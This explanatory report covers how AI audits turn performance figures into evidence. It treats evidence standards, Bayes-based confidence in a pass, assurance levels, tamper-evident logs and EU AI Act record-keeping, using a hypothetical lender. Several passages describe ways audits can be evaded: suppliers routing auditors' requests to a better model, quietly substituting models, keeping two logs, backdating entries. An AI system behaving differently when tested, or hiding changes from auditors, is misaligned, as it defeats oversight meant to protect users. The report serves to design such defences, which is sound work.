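# How AI audits turn performance figures into evidence of quality and legal compliance

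## What an AI audit is, and when a performance figure counts as evidence

An AI audit is a systematic check of a claim about an AI system against stated criteria, in which an auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. The claim may concern quality (a model's predictions are accurate enough for their purpose) or law (a system meets the duties that a statute places on its user). Customers, investors, insurers and regulators rely on the result because they usually cannot inspect the system themselves. AI auditing takes most of its vocabulary from two much older practices, the auditing of company accounts by accountants and the auditing of factories and hospitals by certification bodies.

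Companies base many of their claims about their AI systems on performance figures, which are numbers from tests, such as the share of cases that a model predicted correctly. On its own, a figure describes how one version of one system did on one set of cases. It becomes evidence for a wider claim when someone other than the company can check where it came from and what it measures.

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year. A model predicts each applicant's chance of default (failure to repay) and approves 60,000. The lender claims the predictions are accurate and the system is lawful. It backs both claims with one accuracy figure from a test its own staff ran.

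### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026), the international guidance for people who audit organisations' internal procedures, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor obtains objective evidence and judges how far the auditee, the organisation under audit, fulfils the audit criteria. A criterion is the rule, standard or threshold for judging the claim. It can come from a contract, a company policy, an industry standard or a statute. If it comes from a statute, the auditor reports "compliance" or "non-compliance". Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Verifiability matters most for the lender, because its assurance that the model is accurate is only a claim until it is backed by evidence, such as a file of past predictions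 and repayments from which an outsider can recalculate the accuracy.

The auditor uses the evidence to make a finding on each criterion, then draws a conclusion from all the findings together. ISO's definition doesn't mention the reader of that conclusion, but the definition accountants use centres on that reader. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts. It states that the conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the subject matter. For the lender, these users could include a bank that buys its loans, a financial regulator or an applicants' association. The five parts of an audit are therefore a claim, a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and a reader who relies on that conclusion.

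The standard also distinguishes attestation engagements from direct engagements. In an attestation engagement, the lender measures its own accuracy, and the auditor checks whether the lender's figure differs materially from what a proper measurement against the criteria would give. Such a difference is called a misstatement. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring.

The auditor has to set the criterion before gathering evidence, because the choice can decide the outcome. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool had marked as high risk, and found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants.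 Using the same data, the developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups, which means that a given score went with about the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. When Vadlamani and colleagues checked both claims with auditing software, the result depended on the definition of fairness they specified. Similarly, the lender's word "accurate" cannot be checked until someone states how much error is acceptable and which errors count.

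### Evaluation, certification, conformity assessment and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. An evaluation can end with a measurement, such as the lender's accuracy figure, and does not need a claim, a threshold or an outside reader. An auditor may use existing evaluations or run new ones, but must then judge the results against a criterion and take responsibility for that judgement.

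A good score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that many developers share, is also no substitute for an audit. Vadlamani and colleagues give several reasons. A deployed model is part of a larger pipeline of data collection and decisions that the benchmark leaves out, and the people involved and the conditions of use change over time. Developers can also engineer their products to do well on the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. In an older example, from the 1990s, the company Pendragon brought a case against Sun Microsystems over results on CaffeineMark, a software benchmark.

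Conformity assessment is the broadest of the neighbouring terms. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, applies it to any demonstration that an object fulfils stated requirements, whether by testing, inspection or other means. An audit here is one way to find out whether the object fulfils them. Afterwards, the product's provider may issue a statement that it does, called a declaration, or an independent body may issue one, called a certification. A certificate thus states one result, which may be based on an audit. The lender could undergo an audit and receive no certificate, because it failed or because nobody offers one. A certificate also carries no legal guarantee in itself. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* places conformity assessment before a product enters the market. This is close to the term's meaning in EU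 law, where it is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements.

"Assurance" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" only for a check on a system's outcomes, which is mostly done after deployment and is somewhat punitive. They use "assurance" for a more constructive review of both outcomes and the process behind them, throughout the system's life. They acknowledge that other researchers also call this wider work auditing. Brundage and colleagues, for example, describe auditors who interview staff and read records of internal decisions. In accounting, assurance is the justified confidence a reader gains in a claim, and an audit is one way to provide it. This definition works whether "audit" is used in the narrow or the wide sense.

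### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Accountants' two tests for evidence apply to AI with little change. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its current evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate.

Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk of a serious misstatement rises, and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves. Appropriateness measures that quality, meaning the evidence's relevance to the claim and its reliability. More of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose the lender tested its model on thirty past loans. One default more or fewer would shift the result by several percentage points, so the evidence is insufficient however carefully the staff collected it. If the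 test instead covered hundreds of thousands of loans from fifteen years ago, there would be plenty of evidence, but the borrowers and the economy may no longer resemble today's. Adding another hundred thousand loans from the same period would not solve that problem.

Relevance depends on whether a procedure tests the claim directly, when the auditor performs it, and how finely it breaks down the information. A single accuracy figure for all applicants only weakly supports a claim about applicants under 25. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second hand, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. By these standards, a figure on one of the lender's slides is relatively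 unreliable. The auditor would get better evidence by rerunning the model on repayment data taken directly from the payment system.

Some further rules in the standard bear on figures like the lender's:

- Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works.
- When an auditor uses information that the company produced, the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. A file of loans with some of the defaults missing can be correct in every line and still give a flattering result.
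- An auditor who picks out particular items, such as the largest loans, cannot project the result onto all the rest.
- Evidence that contradicts the company's claims is audit evidence too, and the auditor has to resolve the inconsistency.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants standard applies the same two measures of evidence, quantity and quality, to subject matter outside financial accounts. New Zealand's standard setter, XRB (2026), defines appropriateness in the same way in its version of ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is now revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), open for comment until December 15, 2026, would introduce a new definition of audit evidence for digital business and strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability.

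The criterion does not carry over so easily. A financial auditor compares accounts with an established reporting framework. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulation sets at least some numerical rules for fairness, such as the four-fifths rule in American employment law (roughly, that no group's selection rate should fall below four fifths of the highest group's), while much work on AI safety assumes that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that rules for the largest AI developers generally require a company to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its content. Without an agreed criterion, even ample and reliable evidence can fail to support a conclusion.

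### What must hold before the lender's figure supports its claims

For the lender, the two tests of evidence turn into seven conditions.

1. The record behind the figure is intact. The lender kept the predictions, the repayments and its decisions about the test, and any later alteration would leave a trace.
2. The model that the staff tested is the model that now decides on applications, with the same settings and the same input data.
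3. The test measures what the word "accurate" promises. This is less simple than it looks, since the lender sees repayments only from the 60,000 applicants it approved and learns nothing directly about the 40,000 it turned down.
4. The measuring instruments agree with a trusted reference. Among borrowers to whom the model gives a 10% chance of default, about one in ten should default, and the auditor's own tools and judgement should have known error rates.
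5. A written link runs from each legal duty to a criterion, a measurement and a record. Without it the accuracy figure has no bearing on the second claim at all, because a model can predict defaults very well and still discriminate unlawfully.
6. The person who checked all this was independent of the lender, including in the matter of who pays, and saw enough to find a fault if there was one.
7. A bad result leads to action. If the lender can note a failed test and carry on as before, its figure gives readers no reason to expect that the system will stay accurate or lawful.

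Any one of the seven conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, the record of a test can be perfect even though the test was run on last year's model. Small doubts about each condition also add up. An auditor who is 90% sure of each one, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 48% sure that all seven hold. In practice the conditions are not fully independent, since a lender with careless records is probably careless elsewhere, and a reader with little at stake may accept some doubt about some of them. But because all seven must hold, an auditor cannot make up for a gap in one with more work on another.

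### What a pass is worth

Suppose the auditor finishes the work and passes the system. How much more confident should a reader now be? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an answer from three numbers. The prior is the reader's probability, before the audit, that the system is sound. The detection rate is the share of faulty systems that the audit correctly flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags. Then:

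chance that a passing system is sound = prior × (1 − false alarm rate) ÷ [prior × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − detection rate)]

If 1,000 lenders like this one were audited and the prior were 80%, 800 would have sound systems and 200 would have faulty ones. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the audit would wrongly flag 40 of the sound systems and pass the other 760. The number of faulty systems that would also pass depends on the detection rate.

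| Detection rate | Sound systems that pass | Faulty systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is sound | Chance that a flagged system is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 760 | 20 | about 97% | about 82% |
| 50% | 760 | 100 | about 88% | about 71% |
| 5% | 760 | 190 | 80% | 20% |

Audits that detect faults at different rates might produce the same signed report, but a pass from each justifies a different level of confidence. If a reader starts out 80% confident that a system is sound, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound systems, the effect of a pass depends on how many faulty systems the audit catches. An audit that catches 90% of them raises the reader's confidence to about 97%, and one that catches half raises it to about 88%. An audit that catches only 5% flags faulty systems as often as sound ones, so a pass leaves the reader's confidence at 80%.

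The false alarm rate has little influence on the value of a pass. If the auditor with the 50% detection rate stopped raising false alarms, the reader's confidence after a pass would rise only from about 88% to about 89%, though false alarms matter a great deal to the sound lenders that fail. The reader's confidence before the audit matters more. A sceptical reader who gives the lender even odds of being sound would be about 90% confident after a pass from the best of the three auditors, and about 66% confident after a pass from the middle one.

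These rates are assumptions, and real ones have to come from testing auditors on systems with known faults. The calculation also treats "faulty" as a single condition, when an audit may be good at finding one kind of fault and miss nearly all of another. An auditor might catch nine in ten honest mistakes in the lender's test data but only one in twenty deliberate deceptions. A pass would then be strong evidence that the staff were careful but almost none that they were honest. Readers often miss this difference. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors actually do.

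### AI Assurance Levels

One remedy is for auditors to state how much confidence their conclusion deserves, as accountants already do in a simple form. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard, an auditor who gives reasonable assurance has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion on the subject matter. An auditor who gives limited assurance has done less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

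In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a longer scale for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade the auditor's confidence in the conclusion rather than the system, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The scale is for developers of frontier systems, which the lender is not, but at each level a reader can ask what the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust, and the same question applies to any auditee.

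| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the system through an interface, some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, sample logs, interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are representative, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
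| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers, or has found a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

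At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor cannot detect intentional concealment or differences between what the documents describe and what the staff do. Brundage and colleagues concede that work of this depth would not qualify as an audit in some other fields. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model matches the deployed one. This can expose negligence and the selective reporting of good results, but a determined fraud could still go undetected. At AAL-3, auditors should catch most concealment, and at AAL-4 they should be able to rule out even deliberate deception by a well-resourced company.

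Brundage and colleagues describe the levels by the kinds of fault that auditors can and cannot find, but they give no detection rates, so a reader cannot apply Bayes' rule to the levels directly. A reader can still judge roughly that, for deliberate deception, an AAL-1 pass belongs near the bottom row of the earlier table, where a pass provides no evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

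They judged that the two upper levels were not yet feasible, and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon. One reason is that at these levels the auditor must be confident that nothing important is missing from what the company hands over. This is hard because small acts can have large effects. An engineer can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. The lender's auditor would face a smaller version of this problem when trying to show that no second, undisclosed model decides some of the applications. Measures that could help include rewards for whistleblowers and compute accounting, in which the auditor tracks how a company used its computing power so that a large hidden training run would leave an unexplained gap.

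Secrecy is another obstacle. The information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a company or government most needs to protect, a conflict familiar from arms control. Software exists that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material from the other, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems outside commercial use. A conclusion at AAL-3 or AAL-4 also has to remain true as the system changes, which calls for monitoring that detects relevant changes and prompts a new examination. Brundage and colleagues see promise in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method by which a company could prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else about it. When they wrote, the method still needed too much computation for practical use at scale.

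## Audit trails: what must be recorded and how tampering is detected

An auditor who wants to recalculate the lender's accuracy figure needs an audit trail, a chronological record of a system's events and of decisions about it that lets other people reconstruct what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. To investigate the complaint, the bank must find out which version of the model was answering customers that day, with which settings, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. Most companies have only parts of an audit trail, and in many these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email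 threads.

### What a usable trail contains

Ojewale and colleagues group the records in an audit trail by stage of the system's life cycle. They wrote about large language models, the kind behind chatbots, but their stages also fit a credit model.

| Stage | What the trail records | The lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Sources and licences of the data, filtering steps, dataset versions, training settings | Which past loans the developers trained on, and which they left out |
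| Choice of model | Name and version, supplier, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, responsible owner | Which model, for which loan products |
| Adaptation, testing and release | Dataset versions, changes of settings, test results and their scope, who authorised the release and on what conditions | Every test run, including the ones with worse results |
| Deployment | Which version went live, when, where and with what settings; who can change it or roll it back | The date of each new version and the cut-off score for approval |
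| Operation | Usage, recurring checks, complaints, incidents, fixes and the reasons for them | Each prediction and decision, staff overrides, later repayments |

Software can record most technical events automatically, but people have to enter the decisions, which ordinary engineering tools often omit. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control within a stated time or scope) and attestations (statements such as "the evaluation was complete"). Each entry records who decided and why, the model or dataset concerned, any conditions, and the supporting documents. If the lender's rules require a test on the latest year of loans, and the head of risk waived that rule because the data arrived late, anyone relying on the accuracy figure would want to know about the waiver.

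All entries share a short set of fields, including the time, the actor, the event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An auditor can use these fields to find every entry about one model, sort the entries by time and check, for example, whether approval came before deployment. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring approval before deployment.

For each of its 100,000 applications, the lender should record the input data (or a cryptographic stand-in for them, called a commitment), the predicted chance of default, the model version, the cut-off, the final decision, and the name and reasons of anyone who overrode the model. The model's recommendation and the final decision need separate fields so that overrides are visible. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, systems that carry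 out tasks by running commands and calling other software. Its recorder stores the action the model proposed separately from the command the software executed and the command's effects, and also stores any human approval. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because this varies between model versions and partly because suppliers' contracts may forbid logging it.

Ojewale and colleagues also published a small software library to show that a company can add such a trail to its existing tools with few changes to its code. They have not yet studied how developers and auditors would use one in practice. They caution that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If the lender's defaults rose a week after a new version went live, the trail would show that sequence, but someone would still have to find out whether the new version caused the increase.

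### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

EU law requires part of such a trail. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12, which Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). A lender that uses a model it built is both provider and deployer. The duty applies to systems in the lender's category from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

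Article 12 lists the required log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises that list as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention approvals, waivers or protection against tampering, so a lender could satisfy the wording with a credit model log that its own staff can rewrite.

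Article 19, as quoted by activemind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, according to aai-institute's guide to record-keeping. Six months is too short for the lender, so the requirement that the period suit the system's purpose matters more here than the minimum. Borrowers may default years after the model's prediction, and a lender that had deleted its predictions by then could not show whether they were right.

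Standards bodies are working out the details in two documents. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to design logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and ties it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the split as deliberate, since an agreement between the international and European bodies aims to prevent duplicate work. According to VDE's summary of a 2025 draft, ISO/IEC 24970 calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It also covers errors and how the system handled them, and prescribes no fixed format.

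CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, so a monthly accuracy check that nobody ran could belong in the lender's log. Where harm is irreversible, the company must keep logs long enough for people to identify the harm and attribute it.

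Neither document is finished. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, Smith reports. CEN opened the European draft for enquiry, a round of comments from national standards bodies, on 28 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. That is later than planned. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced special measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. Even after publication, a European standard gives a presumption of compliance with the Act only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. The quality management standard was cited in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Until the logging standard is cited too, the lender has to interpret Article 12 for itself, perhaps with the non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

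### Hashes, chains, trees and witnesses

Most logs are ordinary files or database tables, and an administrator can change a line without leaving a trace. Auditors can detect such changes with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an applicant's income gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who noted a record's hash last year can therefore check whether the record has changed by hashing it again and comparing the two hashes.

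A hash stored beside the record offers much less protection, because anyone who changes the record can also recompute the hash. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) makes this point about a prototype logging system, whose checksums reveal accidental damage but not deliberate changes by the operator. The auditor therefore needs to hold the hashes independently, which would be tedious with 100,000 of them.

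A hash chain reduces them to one. The software hashes each record together with the hash before it:

hash *n* = H(hash *n* − 1, record *n*)

The final hash then depends on every record. If someone at the lender alters record 40,000, its hash changes, which changes hash 40,001, and so on up to hash 100,000. An auditor who holds only the final 32-byte hash can recompute the chain and find that the result no longer matches. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different logs of the same length with the same final hash are impractical to find. Given two such logs, one could step backwards through both chains until the inputs to a step differed while the outputs agreed, and the hash function makes such a pair of inputs impractical to find. The auditor can rule out logs of a different length by also noting the number of records.

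This works only if the auditor received the final hash before the alteration. A computer can rebuild a chain of 100,000 records in a fraction of a second, and the rebuilt chain is valid. The checking tool in Ojewale and colleagues' library recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. On its own, it would catch an edit made without recalculating the later hashes, but not a complete rewrite. For this reason, they suggest adding signatures and storing hashes with an outside service.

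A chain is also awkward for checking a single record. To confirm that one rejected applicant's record belongs to the log, the auditor would need every later record too. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then repeatedly pairs the hashes and hashes each pair until only one, the root, remains. If a level has an odd number of hashes, the software duplicates the last one. The lender's 100,000 hashes shrink to 50,000, then 25,000, then 12,500, and reach the root after 17 rounds, because 100,000 lies between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072).

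To prove that the applicant's record is in the log, the lender gives the auditor the record and one neighbouring hash from each of the 17 levels below the root. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining neighbour. The final result should equal the root. The 17 neighbouring hashes total 544 bytes, and the auditor reads no one else's application. In Beshane's tests with 100,000 records, the check took about four microseconds.

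Next, the lender signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. In Beshane's prototype, the signed statement also includes the number of records, the first and last sequence numbers, the period covered and the hash of the previous statement, so an auditor would notice a missing batch. Building the tree for 100,000 records and signing it took 97 milliseconds. The auditor has to get the public key from an independent source, because a forger could sign a false log with a new key and send that key along with the log.

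The signature stops the lender from disowning a root, but the lender could still rewrite the log next month, sign it again and backdate it. Each root therefore needs a dated copy outside the lender's control, which could be held by the regulator or a commercial timestamping service, or on a public register or blockchain. The copy is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the applicants.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several kinds of witness. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Parties who have agreed on an intermediary may find a timestamping service or a public register simpler and cheaper than a blockchain. The blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they all trust. Recording one root on it for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, which would cover one entry for each of the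 lender's applications in a year. A European lender can also use a qualified timestamp, which EU law presumes to be intact. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) describes a system, still under construction, that would use these timestamps for the logs of AI agents.

### The cost of waiting for the disk

Hashing and signing a record is fast. Making sure the record will survive a crash before the system acts on the decision is slower. When a program writes a record, the operating system usually holds it in memory and copies it to disk later. If the system replies at once and the power fails before the record is copied, the decision has taken effect but its record is lost. As Beshane points out, a system must either wait for the disk or accept this risk, and cryptography can't remove that choice.

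Beshane measured how much a system slows down when it waits for each audit record to reach the disk. The published code for an earlier Beshane paper did not reproduce the paper's performance figures. The new prototype is a smaller system, rebuilt so that others can test every claim. It applies a simple text-matching rule to each request, records the decision and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached the disk. The experiment covered four modes, three prompt lengths and one, four or eight parallel workers. Beshane ran each combination 20 times in random order, with 1,000 measured requests per run, on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. The main comparison, chosen in advance, used four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

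| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, still in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data forced to disk before the reply | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Signed record, data and file details forced to disk before the reply | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Forcing each record to disk cut the rate from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Adding workers did not help, because only one record at a time can take the next place in the sequence. With one, four and eight workers, the rate stayed near 243 requests a second, while the median wait grew from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds.

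Logging adds a negligible delay for the lender, which receives 100,000 applications a year, or about one every five minutes. At 242 a second, the prototype could log them all in about seven minutes. A few milliseconds make no difference to someone waiting for a loan decision, so the lender has no performance reason to reply before the record is safely stored.

A payment company that screens 10,000 card transactions a second would need at least 42 separate logs at the rate Beshane measured. Each log would have its own sequence, so an auditor would need some other way to establish the order of events across them. The company could instead hold records in memory before copying them to disk, but if it copied them every five seconds, a power failure could erase up to 50,000 records. A common compromise in databases is to write many records to disk together. With 100 records per write, the rate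 would rise to about 24,000 a second if each write took no longer than before, but each customer would wait slightly longer for the batch to fill. Beshane did not test this arrangement. The benchmark also used one machine and left out the network and the AI model, so the ratio between the modes may differ on other hardware.

### What a valid chain cannot show

If the auditor recomputes every hash in the lender's log and each root matches the witness's copy, the auditor knows that nobody has altered the recorded entries since the witness received the roots. But some events may never have entered the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Beshane's prototype offers no protection if a request bypasses the logging software. Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal removed records, but not events that never received a number.

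To find missing events, the auditor must compare the log with records kept elsewhere. The lender's payment system should show 60,000 loans paid out, and each needs a matching log entry. The 40,000 rejections are harder to check because no money moved, and they are also where an applicant would look for unlawful discrimination. The lender could send every applicant a signed receipt for the log entry, as Beshane's prototype does for each request. An applicant who kept the receipt could later demand the matching record.

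Another approach is to make unlogged action impossible. Racioppi's design places the logging software between an AI agent and its tools, which reject any request that bypasses the software. The lender could similarly set up its letter-writing system to send a decision only if it has a log receipt. Test runs need the same control, because staff could otherwise test the model ten times and log only the best result, leaving a genuine but misleading record. The lender could prevent this by storing the test data on a system that logs every use. Racioppi has not yet measured how complete such a log is in practice.

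Entries can also be false from the start. Beshane's prototype does not authenticate the model name, user name or time that the calling software supplies, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an intruder who controls the machine can write whatever they like from then on. Separate methods are needed to prove that version 7 of the lender's model produced a prediction, even if the log entry names that version. Similarly, a manager could record that a credit committee approved the release when the committee never met. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that approvers sign the specific action with their own keys, so that a colleague cannot enter an approval for them. An auditor can also interview the committee or compare a sample of entries with the original documents.

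Outside witnesses help expose backdated entries. If a complaint arrives in June and the lender then invents an approval dated March, the new entry cannot match the roots the witness received in March. But the protection begins only when the witness receives a root. With daily roots, the lender has up to a day to leave out or reword an embarrassing record, as Racioppi acknowledges for the interval between checkpoints. Hourly roots would reduce that to an hour.

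The lender might also keep two logs, showing the regulator one with every default and the bank that buys its loans another with some defaults missing. Each log would have an unbroken chain and a genuine signature. Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", but the proof only rules out two different logs with the same final hash, so a company could still keep two logs with different final hashes. To expose the deception, the regulator and the bank must compare their final hashes, or both must rely on a witness that accepts only one final hash for each period. Two different final hashes signed by the lender for the same period would be strong evidence against it.

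A witness that holds only 32 bytes cannot restore a lost log. If the lender deletes everything, the auditor can establish that records once existed but not what they contained. The lender's regulator or auditor could require a second copy outside the lender's control, but applicants' data might then leak from that copy too.

### Personal data in a log that nobody may edit

The lender's log would contain incomes, debts and addresses, and link each to a prediction about a named person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. These rules conflict with a log designed so that any deletion shows up as tampering. Article 19 of the AI Act addresses the conflict only in part, by allowing data-protection law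 to change how long logs must be kept.

One answer is to log commitments instead of raw data. The lender stores the application in a separate encrypted database and puts only its hash in the log. In a dispute, the lender discloses the application, and the auditor checks it against the hash. Racioppi presents this as a way to meet the GDPR's data minimisation rule. When the lender has to erase someone's data, it can delete the database entry without invalidating the chain of hashes.

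However, Beshane warns that hashing does not protect fields with few possible values. If the lender hashed incomes rounded to the nearest thousand, from zero to 200,000, there would be only 201 possibilities, and anyone could hash them all and look for the match. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and storing that number with the encrypted data. Guessing the record is practically impossible without that number, which the lender can delete along with the application. Lawyers and courts would have to decide whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

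The size of a record can also reveal something about its contents. Kao notes that an unusually long entry in a medical log may indicate a scan or a lengthy clinical note, and proposes making entries out of hashes so that they are all the same size.

Auditors rarely need to see every event. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. This protection holds only while the audit is cooperative, because a court that obtained the key from which the software derives all the keys for a period could read every event in it. Ojewale and colleagues add that the company should log each inspection of the trail, and that trails should not become an excuse for surveillance of staff. The lender's record of overrides, for instance, also shows how each loan officer works.

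Once the lender erases an application and its random number, the hash still shows that a record existed, but nobody can use it to recalculate the accuracy figure. The lender therefore has to decide in advance how long it needs the full data. A defensible period would run until the loan's outcome is known and the time for complaints has passed, which for a five-year loan is far longer than the AI Act's six months. The lender would need to justify that period under data-protection law, and could shorten it for fields that the model never used.

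## Showing that the tested system is the one in use

A matching version number doesn't prove that the tested system is the one in use, because a system can change while its version number stays the same. If the lender's log lists version 7 of its model for both the accuracy test and today's applications, the auditor still needs another way to check whether the system changed between the test and the decision.

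A test result applies to the whole configuration that was tested. For the lender, this includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code that prepares each applicant's data, and the cut-off score for approval. For a chatbot, it also includes the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before the user's text), the tools the model can call, and filters on its inputs and outputs. If the lender raised its cut-off, the predictions would be just as accurate, but different people would get loans, and an earlier finding of no discrimination might no longer hold.

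Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes how a chatbot supplier can save money by quietly changing the configuration behind an unchanged model name. The supplier can answer from a smaller model at busy times, store the weights at lower precision (quantization), drop earlier parts of the conversation, allow less reasoning, or reuse a stored answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds two cases in which the developer is not to blame: a routing service between the developer and the user substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker tampers with the text in transit.

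A system can also change by accident. If a credit bureau started reporting monthly income instead of yearly income, the weights of the lender's model would stay the same, but its predictions would be badly wrong. A supplier could also deliberately mislead an auditor by recognising the auditor's requests and sending only those to the good model, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes this tactic, benchmark evasion, among the attacks that an audit of model substitution has to withstand.

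### When two versions are the same system

Some changes are harmless, so the auditor first needs a rule for how much a system may change before it counts as a different one. Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change made after a high-risk system reaches the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment. The recital is slightly broader than the article because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system.

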